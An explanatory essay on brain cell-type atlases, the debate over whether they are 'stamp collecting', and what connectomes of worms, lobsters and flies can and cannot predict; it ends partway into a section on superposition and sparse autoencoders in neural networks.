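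### How to take a census of cells

In *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023) took a census of the whole mouse brain. They cut brains into known regions, separated the tissue into single cells and sequenced the RNA in about seven million of them, equal to roughly 5 percent of the cells in one mouse brain. This gave them a table of RNA molecule counts, with a row for each cell and a column for each gene. They discarded rows from damaged cells or from two cells that had stuck together, and kept about four million. With human brains, researchers usually sequence only the RNA in the nucleus, because freezing the donated tissue breaks open the rest of the cell.

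The next step is clustering, which means putting similar rows together. Here is a made-up table with four cells and four genes:

| | *Gad1* | *Slc17a7* | *Sst* | *Pvalb* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell A | 9 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Cell B | 7 | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| Cell C | 8 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Cell D | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

A simple way to measure the distance between two cells is to add up the differences between their rows, gene by gene. Cells A and B are 2 + 0 + 3 + 1 = 6 apart. Cell C is 27 from A and 23 from B, and cell D is at least 39 from each of the others. If we cluster cells that are less than 10 apart, we get three types: A with B, C alone and D alone. With a limit of 30, C joins A and B, leaving two types. With a limit of 5, every cell is its own type. Real clustering programs use thousands of genes and better measures of similarity, but somebody still has to decide how different two groups of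 cells must be to count as two types.

Yao and colleagues sorted brain cells at four levels. The finest level has 5,322 clusters, which they also call types. They grouped these into 1,201 supertypes, 338 subclasses and 34 classes, mainly by the genes for transcription factors, the proteins that turn other genes on and off.

To name a cluster, researchers look for marker genes, which are active in that cluster and in few others. In the toy table, *Gad1* marks inhibitory neurons, which make the neurons they contact less likely to fire, and *Slc17a7* marks excitatory ones, which do the opposite. Cells A and B would be *Sst* neurons and C a *Pvalb* neuron. Hardly any fine type has its own marker gene, so researchers rely on combinations of genes.

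Breaking up the tissue destroys the information about where each cell was. To recover it, Yao and colleagues cut another mouse brain into 59 thin slices and used a microscope to detect RNA from 500 chosen genes in about 4.3 million cells, all still in place. They then matched each cell to the cluster it most resembled. Most types occupied particular parts of the brain.

### Thousands of types

The US National Institutes of Health set up the BRAIN Initiative Cell Census Network in 2017 to catalogue the cell types of mammalian brains. Reported costs range from $250 million, in Quanta Magazine's *New Cell Atlases Reveal Untold Variety in the Brain and Beyond*, to $375 million, in a New York Times article by Zimmer (2023).

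In October 2023 the network published 21 papers, which describe more than 3,000 types of human brain cell, according to The Transmitter's *Vast diversity of human brain cell types revealed*. The biggest survey covered the whole brain. According to the Allen Institute's *Whole Human Brain Taxonomy*, researchers took more than three million nuclei from about 100 places in the brains of three donors and sorted them into 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters. A neuroscientist commenting on Alzforum cautioned that three people were not enough for a complete map. The midbrain and hindbrain, which neuroscientists have studied less than the cerebrum, had the greatest variety of cells. For another paper, researchers compared eight areas of the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer, and found the same 24 major types in all of them, but in different proportions.

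Ten papers on the mouse brain followed in December 2023, including the one by Yao and colleagues. The press release, PR Newswire's *Scientists unveil first complete cellular map of adult mouse brain* (2023), describes an atlas of "every cell", an exaggeration, since the survey sequenced one cell in twenty. In the release, Hongkui Zeng, who led the Yao study, called the result a complete parts list. She added that her colleagues expected neuroscientists to spend the next 20 years finding out what the cell types do.

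The mouse list is longer than the human one, probably only because researchers have sampled the mouse brain more thoroughly. Zeng told Quanta Magazine that she expected the human brain to have between 5,000 and 10,000 cell types.

A successor programme, the BRAIN Initiative Cell Atlas Network, took over in 2022. EIN Presswire's *Scientists Complete First Drafts of Developing Mammalian Brain Cell Atlases* reports that in November 2025 researchers published 12 studies of how cell types arise as the brain develops. A year later the network published more than two dozen studies of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help select movements and form habits. Cyprus Mail's *Cellular atlas created for the basal ganglia, a key brain region* (2026) reports that the researchers examined 21 million human cells and millions more from mice and monkeys, and hope to finish an atlas of the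 whole human brain in 2028. In Europa Press' *Un mapa de 25 millones de células cerebrales*, Fenna Krienen, one of the researchers, compared the result to version 1.0 of the Human Genome Project, "or 0.1".

A preprint from the programme gives a much shorter list than the earlier censuses, partly because it covers only one brain region. Johansen, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-species consensus atlas of the primate basal ganglia*, sorted 1.8 million nuclei from humans, macaques and marmosets into 61 groups that all three species share. They kept neuroscientists' existing names where they could. One group was new to them, a rare type of neuron that makes up about 1 percent of the region's most common class of neuron. Genetic variants associated with schizophrenia tend to lie near genes active in this rare type.

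### Rutherford's remark

People usually attribute the remark "All science is either physics or stamp collecting" to the physicist Ernest Rutherford, and it is easy to make about a project whose main product is a sorted list. Rutherford may well have said it, but the evidence is second-hand. The earliest trace that Today in Science History mentions is a paraphrase in a 1939 book by John Desmond Bernal, published two years after Rutherford's death. According to Campbell, in *Quotes By and About Rutherford*, the usual wording comes from Patrick Blackett, who had worked with Rutherford in Cambridge and recalled the remark in a 1954 lecture. Campbell considers the remark reasonably accurate for its time, since chemists and botanists were still often sorting things into categories.

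Some neuroscientists have criticized the census along similar lines. In *A brief history of somatostatin interneuron taxonomy*, Agmon and Barth (2024) give the view of experimenters who have to use the lists. The charge of stamp collecting combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others: the types are artefacts of the chosen clustering threshold, a cell's type does not reveal what the cell does, and cataloguing takes the place of theory.

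### Are the types artefacts of the threshold?

Agmon and Barth study inhibitory neurons that contain somatostatin, a small signalling molecule encoded by the *Sst* gene. An early census of the cortex listed three types of these neurons, later ones listed six, then about 20, then 45, and the 2023 mouse atlas lists 73. Some of this growth came from sampling more of the brain, since only 38 of the 73 types belong mainly to the neocortex, the largest part of the cerebral cortex. But going from three to 38 is still a large increase, and Agmon and Barth know of no functional differences between the finest types. They add that dividing experimental results among 73 categories defeats the purpose of classifying neurons, which is to simplify the data.

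To see how a program could find types that aren't there, suppose the activity of some gene varies evenly from 0 to 10 across a population of neurons. A program set to find two clusters will split the population at 5, and one set to find five will split it at 2, 4, 6 and 8. Either way, neighbouring clusters will differ in the activity of that gene, because the program used that activity to separate them.

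Yao and colleagues tested how stable their clusters were by setting aside a fifth of the cells at a time and checking whether a classifier trained on the rest assigned them to their original groups. It was right 87 percent of the time for the median cluster and 98 percent for the median subclass. The sorting is therefore repeatable, but this doesn't show that there are gaps between the types. Evenly spread cells would also mostly be assigned to their original clusters, with errors near the boundaries. We would expect the lower figure for clusters if many of the finest types shade into one another.

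Better evidence comes from Patch-seq, which takes several measurements from the same neuron. As *Multimodal Nature of the Single-cell Primate Brain Atlas* describes, a researcher attaches a fine glass pipette to a living neuron, records its electrical behaviour and fills it with dye to reveal its shape. The researcher then sucks out most of the cell's contents and sequences the RNA. In *Phenotypic variation of transcriptomic cell types in mouse motor cortex*, researchers did this with 1,329 neurons and could reconstruct the shapes of 646. According to Agmon and Barth's summary, gene activity, shape and electrical behaviour changed gradually and together within each family of types, which casts doubt on whether the finest types are distinct.

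Some of the finest cell types may also be temporary states of a single type. A cell's type is supposed to last, whereas its state depends on what is happening to it now. The RNA in a neuron reflects both, because neurons turn genes on and off in response to their recent activity. Sequencing destroys the cell, so researchers can't check later whether it would still be classified as the same type. Agmon and Barth suspect that some of the finest distinctions reflect how active a neuron had been, the state of the brain when researchers collected the cell, or its exact position in the tissue. They compare these differences to variation in a plant's leaves, which may be smaller in the sun and larger in the shade, while the structure of the flower stays the same throughout a species.

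One of the October 2023 studies examined living tissue from 75 people who were having brain surgery. According to The Transmitter, these people tended to have all the same cell types, but gene activity within a type differed from person to person. Age, sex and other demographic factors did not explain most of the variation, and Trygve Bakken, who worked on the study, suggested that life experience might.

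The coarser types are much harder to dismiss as artefacts. Agmon and Barth accept ten or so supertypes of somatostatin neuron in the neocortex, because these largely agree with the groups researchers find from shape and electrical behaviour. The 61 groups in the basal ganglia also have counterparts in several species, which would be unlikely if the boundaries were arbitrary. The match across species is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because Johansen and colleagues adjusted the boundaries of their clusters to make the species match as well as possible. They also could not settle some ambiguous cases from RNA alone, and had to add data on where the cells were, how they fired and which parts of their DNA were accessible.

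The threshold objection therefore applies to the headline numbers, 3,313 and 5,322, which would change if researchers chose a different level, but not to the larger groups or the finding that neurons vary a great deal.

### Does a cell's type reveal what it does?

Agmon and Barth illustrate the worry with a story about Martian scientists who have sequenced the genome of every species on Earth from a distance. Even with this complete database, the Martians cannot agree whether the leopard eats the gazelle or the gazelle eats the leopard. Researchers on the census acknowledge the same problem. In his article about the October 2023 papers, Zimmer wrote that the researchers had only a dim notion of what the newly discovered cells do.

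Still, a neuron's type predicts some of its properties. Gouwens and colleagues (2020) used Patch-seq on inhibitory neurons in the mouse visual cortex to look for groups of cells that were alike in gene activity, shape and electrical behaviour. They found 28, according to *microRNA-dependent regulation of gene expression in GABAergic interneurons*, while the census of the same area had about 60 inhibitory types based on genes alone. Thirteen of the 28 groups were somatostatin neurons, and these correspond reasonably well to the ten supertypes that Agmon and Barth accept. Roughly speaking, gene activity predicts a neuron's shape and firing pattern, but at about half the resolution of the census.

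These recordings came from brain slices in a dish, where the neurons were not taking part in perception or behaviour. Bugeon, Duffield and colleagues (2022), in *A transcriptomic axis predicts state modulation of cortical interneurons*, measured activity in living mice. They gave neurons in the visual cortex a protein that glows more brightly when a neuron is active, and watched them through a microscope while the mice rested or ran on a floating ball. Sometimes the mice saw a grey screen, and sometimes moving stripes, photographs of natural scenes or visual noise. The researchers then removed and sliced the brains, located the RNA of 72 genes in the slices, and matched the cells in the slices to those they had watched. They identified 1,090 inhibitory neurons from four mice and sorted them into five subclasses, which they divided into 11 types and 35 subtypes.

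Responses to images differed between subclasses, the broadest level of the classification. When images appeared, the *Sncg* subclass became less active, while most cells in the other four subclasses became more active. The researchers found no significant differences between types or subtypes within a subclass. With an average of about 31 cells per subtype, they could have missed small differences, but the sample was large enough to reveal another kind of difference.

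These were related to how alert the mouse was. Some neurons were most active when the mouse ran, and others when it sat still and its cortex was producing slow, synchronized waves. Here the finer divisions did matter. One type within the *Pvalb* subclass fired more during the slow waves and another fired more during running, a difference that averaging over the subclass would have hidden.

But the researchers could predict most of the differences between subtypes from a single number. This number was a cell's position along the main direction in which gene activity varied among the cells. It is a weighted sum of gene activities, like the score of a linear probe, except that the researchers did not fit the weights to the behaviour they wanted to predict. Subtypes towards one end fired more during running, while those towards the other fired more at rest, had narrower electrical pulses and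 sent less of their axon to the cortex's top layer.

The same study adds to the evidence that fine types are divisions of a continuum. In one type, one subtype seemed more active during running and the other at rest. Bugeon and colleagues describe the boundary between them as somewhat arbitrary. A cell's position on the continuum between the two subtypes predicted its behaviour better than its subtype did.

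So a few broad types and a position on one scale predict a good deal about when these neurons fire. That is useful, but it falls well short of explaining what they do for the animal. The study measured correlations in inhibitory neurons in the upper layers of one area. The researchers didn't switch off any subtype to see how the mouse's vision would change. Even a perfect prediction of when a cell fires would not show which neurons it receives signals from or sends them to.

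The critics are largely right on this point, and the people who run the census do not really dispute it. *Brain Cell Atlas*, a data management plan from the US National Institute of Mental Health, acknowledges that researchers have yet to fully integrate the data into new insights about brain function. Joshua Sanes, a Harvard biologist who was not involved in the October 2023 papers, told The Transmitter that sorting cells by gene activity complements sorting them by shape and physiology, and does not always overlap with it.

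### Does cataloguing take the place of theory?

This is the hardest of the claims to test, because we can't see what else neuroscientists would have done with the money. Agmon and Barth raise the same question about a project to sequence every species with complex cells. They wonder whether biologists would learn more by sequencing fewer species and studying each more deeply.

Theorists are still working, but many make little use of the finer cell types. For example, *State modulation in spatial networks with three interneuron subtypes* covers much the same subject as Bugeon and colleagues, the effect of brain state on cortical activity, using a model with three types of inhibitory neuron. The mouse atlas has 1,050 clusters of inhibitory neurons in the cortex and nearby structures. Three types may be enough to explain the phenomenon, or perhaps nobody yet knows how to use the finer types.

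Still, the study by Bugeon and colleagues could not have been done without a census. They took their subtypes from an earlier survey of gene activity in the visual cortex and used its clusters to identify the cells they had watched. They ended up describing the cells with one scale instead of 35 subtypes, the kind of simplification one hopes for from theory. Modellers also use census data. In 2026 Verasztó, Roussel and colleagues, in *A multimodal spatial atlas of transcriptomic, morphological, and electrophysiological cell type densities*, combined gene-based types with shape and electrical behaviour across the mouse brain, because models of the brain need all three and existing atlases did not provide them together.

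Defenders of the census also reply, more practically, that it lets researchers make tools that target one type of cell at a time. Many genes turn on in a cell only if a particular stretch of DNA, a switch like the one that Casgevy disables, is active there. If an atlas shows that a switch is active in only one type of brain cell, researchers can put a copy of it in a harmless virus, next to a gene of their choice. The virus may enter many types of cell, but ideally the gene will turn on only in the intended type, where it might make the cells glow, fire or stop firing.

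Researchers have tried this in mice with symptoms like those of Parkinson's disease, which disrupts the basal ganglia. UA.News' *Scientists profile 25 million cells for basal ganglia map* reports that a gene therapy aimed at one subgroup of basal ganglia cells worked as well as a broader version and was safer. *Creierul uman, cartografiat la un nivel fără precedent* (Dumitrescu, 2026) says the researchers used information about the region's cells to develop the therapy, which reduced tremor in the mice. Nobody has tested it in people, and Joseph Ecker, a leader of the basal ganglia work, told Cyprus Mail that treatments based on the atlas were still years away.

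The experiment is a good answer to the charge that a census is only a collection, since it changed a chosen part of the brain and improved the animals' movement. It's less clear that this kind of work needed thousands of types. In *A Toolkit for Targeted Neuromodulation of Striatal Direct Pathway Neurons* (2026), Hong, Zhang and colleagues also relieved movement problems in such mice by targeting the neurons of the "direct pathway", one of two main routes through the basal ganglia. Neuroscientists had identified these neurons through decades of work on anatomy and physiology. A census can help researchers find a suitable switch for cells they already want to reach, and it may suggest new cells to try, but they still have to work out which cells are worth changing.

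The tools don't exist yet for most types. Agmon and Barth accept ten supertypes of somatostatin neuron, but could find ways to target only five individually. More than 560 studies have used a mouse strain that gives access to all somatostatin neurons at once, mixing cells that may have different roles. Targeting a single marker gene often doesn't help. For example, *Calb2* is active in one supertype of somatostatin neuron, but also in a different subclass of inhibitory neuron. Researchers can solve this by breeding mice in which an added gene turns on only if *Sst* and *Calb2* have both been active in the cell, which is the AND function again. Using three or four genes would be more precise, but most laboratories could not afford the breeding.

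Agmon and Barth point out that the first goal of the BRAIN Initiative, in 2014, was to identify the different cell types and provide experimental access to them. They think researchers have put most of their effort into identification and should now work on access. They want tools that let experimenters switch each cell type on and off during behaviour and trace which cells send it signals and which receive signals from it.

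## What a wiring diagram adds to a list of cells

A connectome is a map of which neurons in a brain connect to which, and by how many synapses. To make one, researchers can cut the brain into extremely thin slices, photograph each slice with an electron microscope and follow every neuron from one picture to the next. An essay published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences calls the connectome the "foundational blueprint of brain function". The best way to test that claim is to look at an animal whose connectome researchers have had for a long time.

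### The worm's wiring diagram

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and Sydney Brenner's group in Cambridge published a wiring diagram of them in 1986. The group labelled the manuscript "The mind of a worm". The work took 15 years, according to *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015). The group's room-sized computer had too little memory, so a technician, Eileen Southgate, traced neurons by hand through stacks of large prints, using coloured pens. The diagram had about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions with muscles and 600 gap junctions, where electrical signals pass directly between cells.

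The label was fairly accurate for some behaviours. The pictures showed a set of neurons just under the skin with an unusual internal structure, and the researchers guessed that these cells sense touch. When they killed the cells with a laser, the worm no longer reacted to a gentle stroke with an eyebrow hair. The wiring also explained which way a healthy worm moves when touched. Touch cells in the tail connect to the circuit for crawling forwards, and those in the head connect to the circuit for crawling backwards, so the worm moves away from the touch.

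The diagram helped much less with the neurons in the head, which control most of what the worm does. They have so many connections that any neuron is within a few steps of nearly any other, and no separate circuits stood out. The pictures also don't show whether a synapse excites or inhibits the next cell. Brenner liked to tell sceptics that his group had found all the wires. That was very nearly true, but neurons can also send signals to cells they aren't wired to.

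### How signals actually spread

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how signals travel through the worm's head. They bred worms whose neurons fire in response to a pulse of light and glow when active. Every 30 seconds they stimulated one neuron and watched the others. Using 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6 percent, stimulating one neuron produced a response in the other that was reliable enough to pass a strict statistical test.

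Pairs of neurons joined by a direct synapse were more likely to pass this test than pairs several steps apart, as expected from the anatomy. But in many directly connected pairs, stimulating the first neuron had no appreciable effect on the second.

A synapse count describes only the direct connection between two neurons, but a measured response may also have travelled through other neurons. For a fairer comparison, the researchers simulated the whole network. They took the strength of each connection from the connectome, guessed its sign (excitatory or inhibitory) from gene activity and made standard assumptions about timing. Pairs that the simulation predicted would respond strongly did tend to have larger measured responses, but overall its predictions were less accurate than guessing the average response every time.

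One reason is that anatomy is a poor guide to a connection's strength and its sign, meaning whether it excites or inhibits. For example, the neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY with one transmitter, but it excites AIY by releasing a different molecule. When the researchers let a computer choose the best signs and strengths for the existing connections, the fit improved but was still poor.

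Another reason is that many signals bypass synapses. Neurons release neuropeptides, small molecules that drift through the fluid between cells and act on any neuron with a matching receptor. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing synapses, and the simulation predicted that three types of neuron would not respond to it, but all three responded strongly. Their responses were weak or absent in mutant worms with a defect in releasing neuropeptides. The researchers found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only in this way. Here a parts list supplied information missing from the connectome, since records of gene activity show that all three types of neuron have receptors for RID's peptides.

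Signals may spread differently in a normal worm. The worms in these measurements were awake but could hardly move, and the genetic changes made the strain sluggish even when free to move.

The connectome looks considerably more useful in a later model from the same laboratory. In *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, signals can travel only along known synapses, but the model learns the strengths of those synapses from the recordings. For worms whose data were not used for fitting, its predictions agreed with the measured responses 92 percent as well as the worms' responses agreed with one another. Models with a shuffled connectome did much worse, and adding connections that the worm doesn't have did not improve the predictions.

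It isn't clear why this worked when the earlier attempt to fit the strengths largely failed, though that attempt relied on simplifying assumptions. The 92 percent is also relative to a ceiling set by how much genetically identical worms vary in their responses to the same stimulus, so a model can come close to the ceiling and still miss a good deal. Matthew Creamer, who worked on the model, acknowledges in The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* that this variability could hide some of the signalling outside synapses. He adds that such signalling may be very important for particular connections even if it accounts for little of the total. A model with only synaptic connections might also reproduce the effect of a peptide signal through an indirect chain of synapses, and we couldn't tell from its predictions alone.

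The wiring seems to help a lot in predicting the worm's responses, but only after someone has recorded the worm's activity to find out how strong the connections are.

### Twenty million versions of one circuit

Research on a well-studied circuit in crabs and lobsters suggests that when researchers infer the strengths of a circuit's connections from its activity, they often can't be confident that they have found the right ones. The circuit, called the stomatogastric ganglion, is a small cluster of neurons that drives the stomach muscles. In its pyloric rhythm, one of several it produces, three groups of neurons fire bursts in a fixed order. Neuroscientists have long known how these neurons connect.

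Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) reduced the circuit to three model neurons and seven synapses. They gave four of the synapses five possible strengths each and the other three six, which makes 5⁴ × 6³ = 135,000 combinations. They also used five versions of the first neuron, five of the second and six of the third, which makes 150 combinations. The versions of each neuron differed in properties such as how they recover from inhibition. They simulated all 135,000 × 150 = 20,250,000 possible circuits.

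About four million circuits, or 20 percent, produced bursts in the right order. For a stricter test, the researchers measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of a cycle and of each burst, in recordings from 99 lobsters. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 percent of the total, all 15 features were in the normal range for lobsters. These circuits included all 150 combinations of neurons. Six of the seven synapses could have any strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh was almost always weak, as it is in real animals. Prinz and colleagues show two circuits with very similar rhythms, though every strength they compare differs by at least a factor of three.

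Circuits with identical synapses could produce quite different rhythms because their neurons differed, so we can't predict a circuit's rhythm from its wiring diagram. We also can't infer the strengths of a circuit's synapses from the fact that its rhythm is normal. We may not even be able to infer the wiring, because a synapse with zero strength is the same as no synapse.

The search identifies circuits that could work, which may not be the ones lobsters have. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich question whether a database of simulations can settle how much real circuits vary. Prinz and colleagues cite some direct evidence that they do vary, from measurements in which the membrane currents of the same identified neuron differed severalfold between animals. Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010) later tested experimentally how far synapses can make up for such differences, in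 *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*.

Newer models of the circuit can also produce similar rhythms with very different parameters. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes a set of circuits whose bursts have the same order and similar timing, even though 7 of the 15 parameters cover more than 94 percent of their allowed range. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* uses 100 different versions of the circuit and finds that the rhythm survives changes to the synapses better than changes to the neurons themselves.

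### A fly's brain with one adjustable number

After all this, one might expect a simulation that has little besides a connectome to fail. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built one of the fruit fly's brain, and it did surprisingly well. It has 127,400 neurons, all following the same simple rule. Each neuron has a voltage that leaks back towards a resting level. When a neuron fires, it changes the voltage of each neuron it connects to:

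change in voltage = ±W × number of synapses

If the second neuron's voltage reaches a threshold, it fires too. The connectome provides the number of synapses, and the sign of their effect depends on which transmitter the first neuron probably uses. Most other values came from earlier research on flies. The researchers had to choose only one number, W, the effect of a single synapse, which is the same throughout the brain.

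The researchers concentrated on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. Activating the sugar-sensing neurons in the simulation made MN9 fire every time. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths at random, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 simulations.

For a harder test, they used the simulation to predict which of 106 types of neuron in the feeding region would make MN9 fire when stimulated. They then stimulated each type in living flies with light. The simulation picked out 11 types, and 10 of them made flies extend the proboscis. Of the 95 types it ruled out, 4 also had this effect. It was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent. That is a little less impressive than it sounds, because answering "no" for every type would have been right for about 87 percent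 of them. It's more impressive that 10 of the 11 positive predictions were correct, and that the simulation found 10 of the 14 types that cause extension.

The simulation's failures are also informative. Stimulating a type of neuron called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, but not simulated ones. Phantom probably inhibits a neuron that inhibits feeding. In the simulation, neurons are silent until something excites them, so that neuron is already silent and inhibiting it has no effect. Another type, Usnea, is important for feeding in real flies but not in the simulation. When the researchers suppressed a gene that Usnea cells need to make neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if the cells were switched off. This suggests that the simulation missed Usnea's role because it leaves out neuropeptides, the same omission that caused problems in the worm.

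The review *Connectomes* describes such simulations as a twin of the wiring rather than of the living brain. They must take signs, strengths and dynamics from other sources, and any mistakes in these affect the results. The fly simulation may work despite such crude assumptions because feeding is close to the senses and the muscles. Shiu and colleagues chose it partly because they already knew which neurons detect the taste and which move the proboscis. The worm's touch response has the same advantage. So does the circuit that *A comprehensive mechanosensory connectome reveals a somatotopically organized neural circuit architecture* (Calle-Schuler, Santana-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) traces from the touch-sensitive bristles on a fly's head. The circuit's layout follows that of the head, which helps explain how a fly cleans the spot that was touched.

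### Filling in the missing strengths

When nobody has measured the connection strengths, researchers can look for values that would let the circuit do its job. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, did this for 64 cell types in the fly's motion pathways. They built an artificial network with the connections from the connectome and trained it to detect motion, letting the training set the unknown properties of neurons and synapses. Then they examined how the individual cells behaved. The network's predictions agreed with recordings of neural activity from 26 earlier studies.

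Janelia's *Researchers combine the power of AI and the connectome* (2024), from the institute where some of the researchers work, says that scientists can now predict the activity of neurons without a single measurement in a living brain. The training used no such measurements, but the researchers had to know that these cells detect motion, which neuroscientists had learned by recording from living flies. If the task of a part of the brain were unknown, there would be nothing to train the network on. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) tried to infer a task from the wiring. He predicted that six cell types in the fly's visual system help it recognize shapes, and left others to test this with recordings.

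Even knowing both the wiring and the task may not be enough to predict a network's activity. *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* found that networks with the same connections can often perform the same task with different internal activity, much like the lobster circuits. Lappalainen and colleagues found that their method is more likely to succeed when each neuron connects to few others, as in real brains, which may be why it worked so well in the fly.

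The remedy is to record from some of the neurons, and a few may be enough. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied this with pairs of simulated networks. One network, the teacher, represents the brain. The other, the student, has the same connections but different settings for individual neurons, such as how readily each one fires. The researchers adjusted the student until it matched the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it also matched the rest.

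It performed well above chance, but the same procedure failed without the connectome. The teachers included two networks with the wiring of real fly circuits, one for movement and one for keeping track of which way the fly is facing. The number of recordings required depends on how many independent patterns the activity contains, not on how many neurons there are. If a thousand neurons only ever rise and fall in combinations of three patterns, a small sample may be enough to work out what the others are doing. But simulated teachers lack complications such as neuropeptides, so a real brain may well require more recordings than the theory suggests.

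*Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* (Ito, Haufler and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of about 67,000 neurons in the mouse visual cortex. The model combines wiring from electron microscopy with measured properties of synapses, the electrical behaviour of each cell type and recordings from living animals. The researchers trained it only on brief responses to moving stripes, but it generalized to natural scenes, which suggests that it has captured more than its training data. As with the simulation of the minimal cell, the researchers had to add a great deal to the list of parts to get this far.

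### A chip with nothing left to measure

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether neuroscientists' usual methods would reveal how a system works if they knew all its parts and connections, knew exactly how each part behaves, and had a complete recording of each part's activity. They used the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers already understand. This chip and its near-twin powered the Apple I and an early Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed one under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, in effect producing its connectome. The resulting simulation is accurate enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording used *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* as the chip's three "behaviours", though they only simulated the games starting up.

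A good explanation of how the chip works was already known, because computer science students learn it. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers held in two small stores called registers. The adder consists of logic gates, and the gates consist of transistors. Most of this explanation doesn't mention individual transistors.

In a lesion study, a researcher destroys part of a system to see what stops working. Jonas and Kording did this by switching off each transistor in turn and checking whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. Some of these affected only one game, so a careless researcher might conclude that a transistor was specific to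 *Donkey Kong*.

No transistor is dedicated to a single game. Each does a small job in a component such as an adder, and a game won't start without that transistor if its startup happens to depend on that job. We can't tell from the result what the job is, and the result probably wouldn't carry over to a fourth game. The small OR, AND and XOR networks have the same problem, since switching off the same unit affects each of them differently.

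The other methods also returned results that look like published findings about brains:

| Method | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors by their connections | Several "types" in different places | All the transistors are physically of one type |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few respond strongly to certain levels of brightness | The five examined have no direct role in setting it |
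| Look for transistors that switch on together | Weak links between pairs, strong coordination overall | The interactions that produce this pattern are very simple |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's future activity | In *Pitfall*, the accumulator (which holds results) has no influence on the registers | It does influence them |
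| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Some match the chip's clock and its switch between reading and writing | Both signals are real but explain little about the processing |

Some of these results are true, including some of the influences the fifth method found. But someone who had only these results could not work out that the chip fetches and carries out instructions, let alone how it adds. None of the methods grouped the transistors into adders and registers and described what each group does, which is how engineers understand the chip.

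The study's title alludes to *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, a 2002 essay by the biologist Yuri Lazebnik. As Jonas and Kording retell it, Lazebnik imagined biologists collecting many identical radios, shooting them with metal particles at close range and recording which damaged components went with which faults. Lazebnik's test of understanding a radio was being able to repair a broken one.

One defence of the methods is that a brain differs from a microprocessor. It is slower, noisier and far more parallel, and nobody designed it. Its regions are also more specialized, so it may make more sense to ask what a neuron responds to than what a transistor responds to. Jonas and Kording accept most of these differences but reply that many of them should make the chip easier to understand, because it has only a few thousand transistors, all of one type, and they behave the same way every time.

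A better defence is that starting a video game was a poor choice of behaviour. Killing the worm's touch cells was also a lesion study, and it worked because the behaviour was simple and the researchers already had a guess about what the cells did. Jonas and Kording largely agree. They write that switching off transistors could have revealed more if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation, but they doubt that neuroscientists can often find a behaviour that engages only one operation in the brain. They also concede that they applied the methods naively and that newer methods may do better.

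They don't dismiss wiring diagrams either, since they needed one to simulate the chip. Kording and the neuroscientist Edward Boyden have since argued, in *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (The Transmitter, 2026), for measuring whole small brains in far more detail, beginning with the worm's.

Jonas and Kording mention artificial neural networks as another computing system that scientists are trying to reverse-engineer. Researchers can record every unit of such a network and switch off any of them, as they can with the chip. But any modules the network has came from training rather than an engineer's design, so researchers have no textbook to check their answers against.

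## How a sparse autoencoder builds a dictionary, and how complete it is

Neurons are the obvious parts to list in a neural network, but many of them are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. One neuron in a small language model, for example, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Knowing that this neuron is active doesn't tell us which of the four is present, so AI researchers looked for other parts to list.

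### More features than neurons

Their search started from a hypothesis about why neurons are polysemantic, which some researchers now dispute. According to this hypothesis, called superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting them share neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the idea with three colours and only two neurons. Suppose the two neurons' activations are (1, 0) for red, (−0.6, 0.8) for green and (−0.6, −0.8) for blue. To find out how much red is present, we use red's direction as the weights of a linear probe and replace a negative score with zero. The other colours work the same way:

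| Colours present | Activation vector | Red reading | Green reading | Blue reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Green | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue | (−0.6, −0.8) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Red and green | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| All three | (−0.2, 0) | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

When only one colour is present, the readings are exactly right, even though both neurons respond to more than one colour. With two colours the readings are too low, and with all three the red disappears. Superposition therefore works well only if features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. This seems plausible for language, since a feature such as the Golden Gate Bridge is irrelevant to most sentences.

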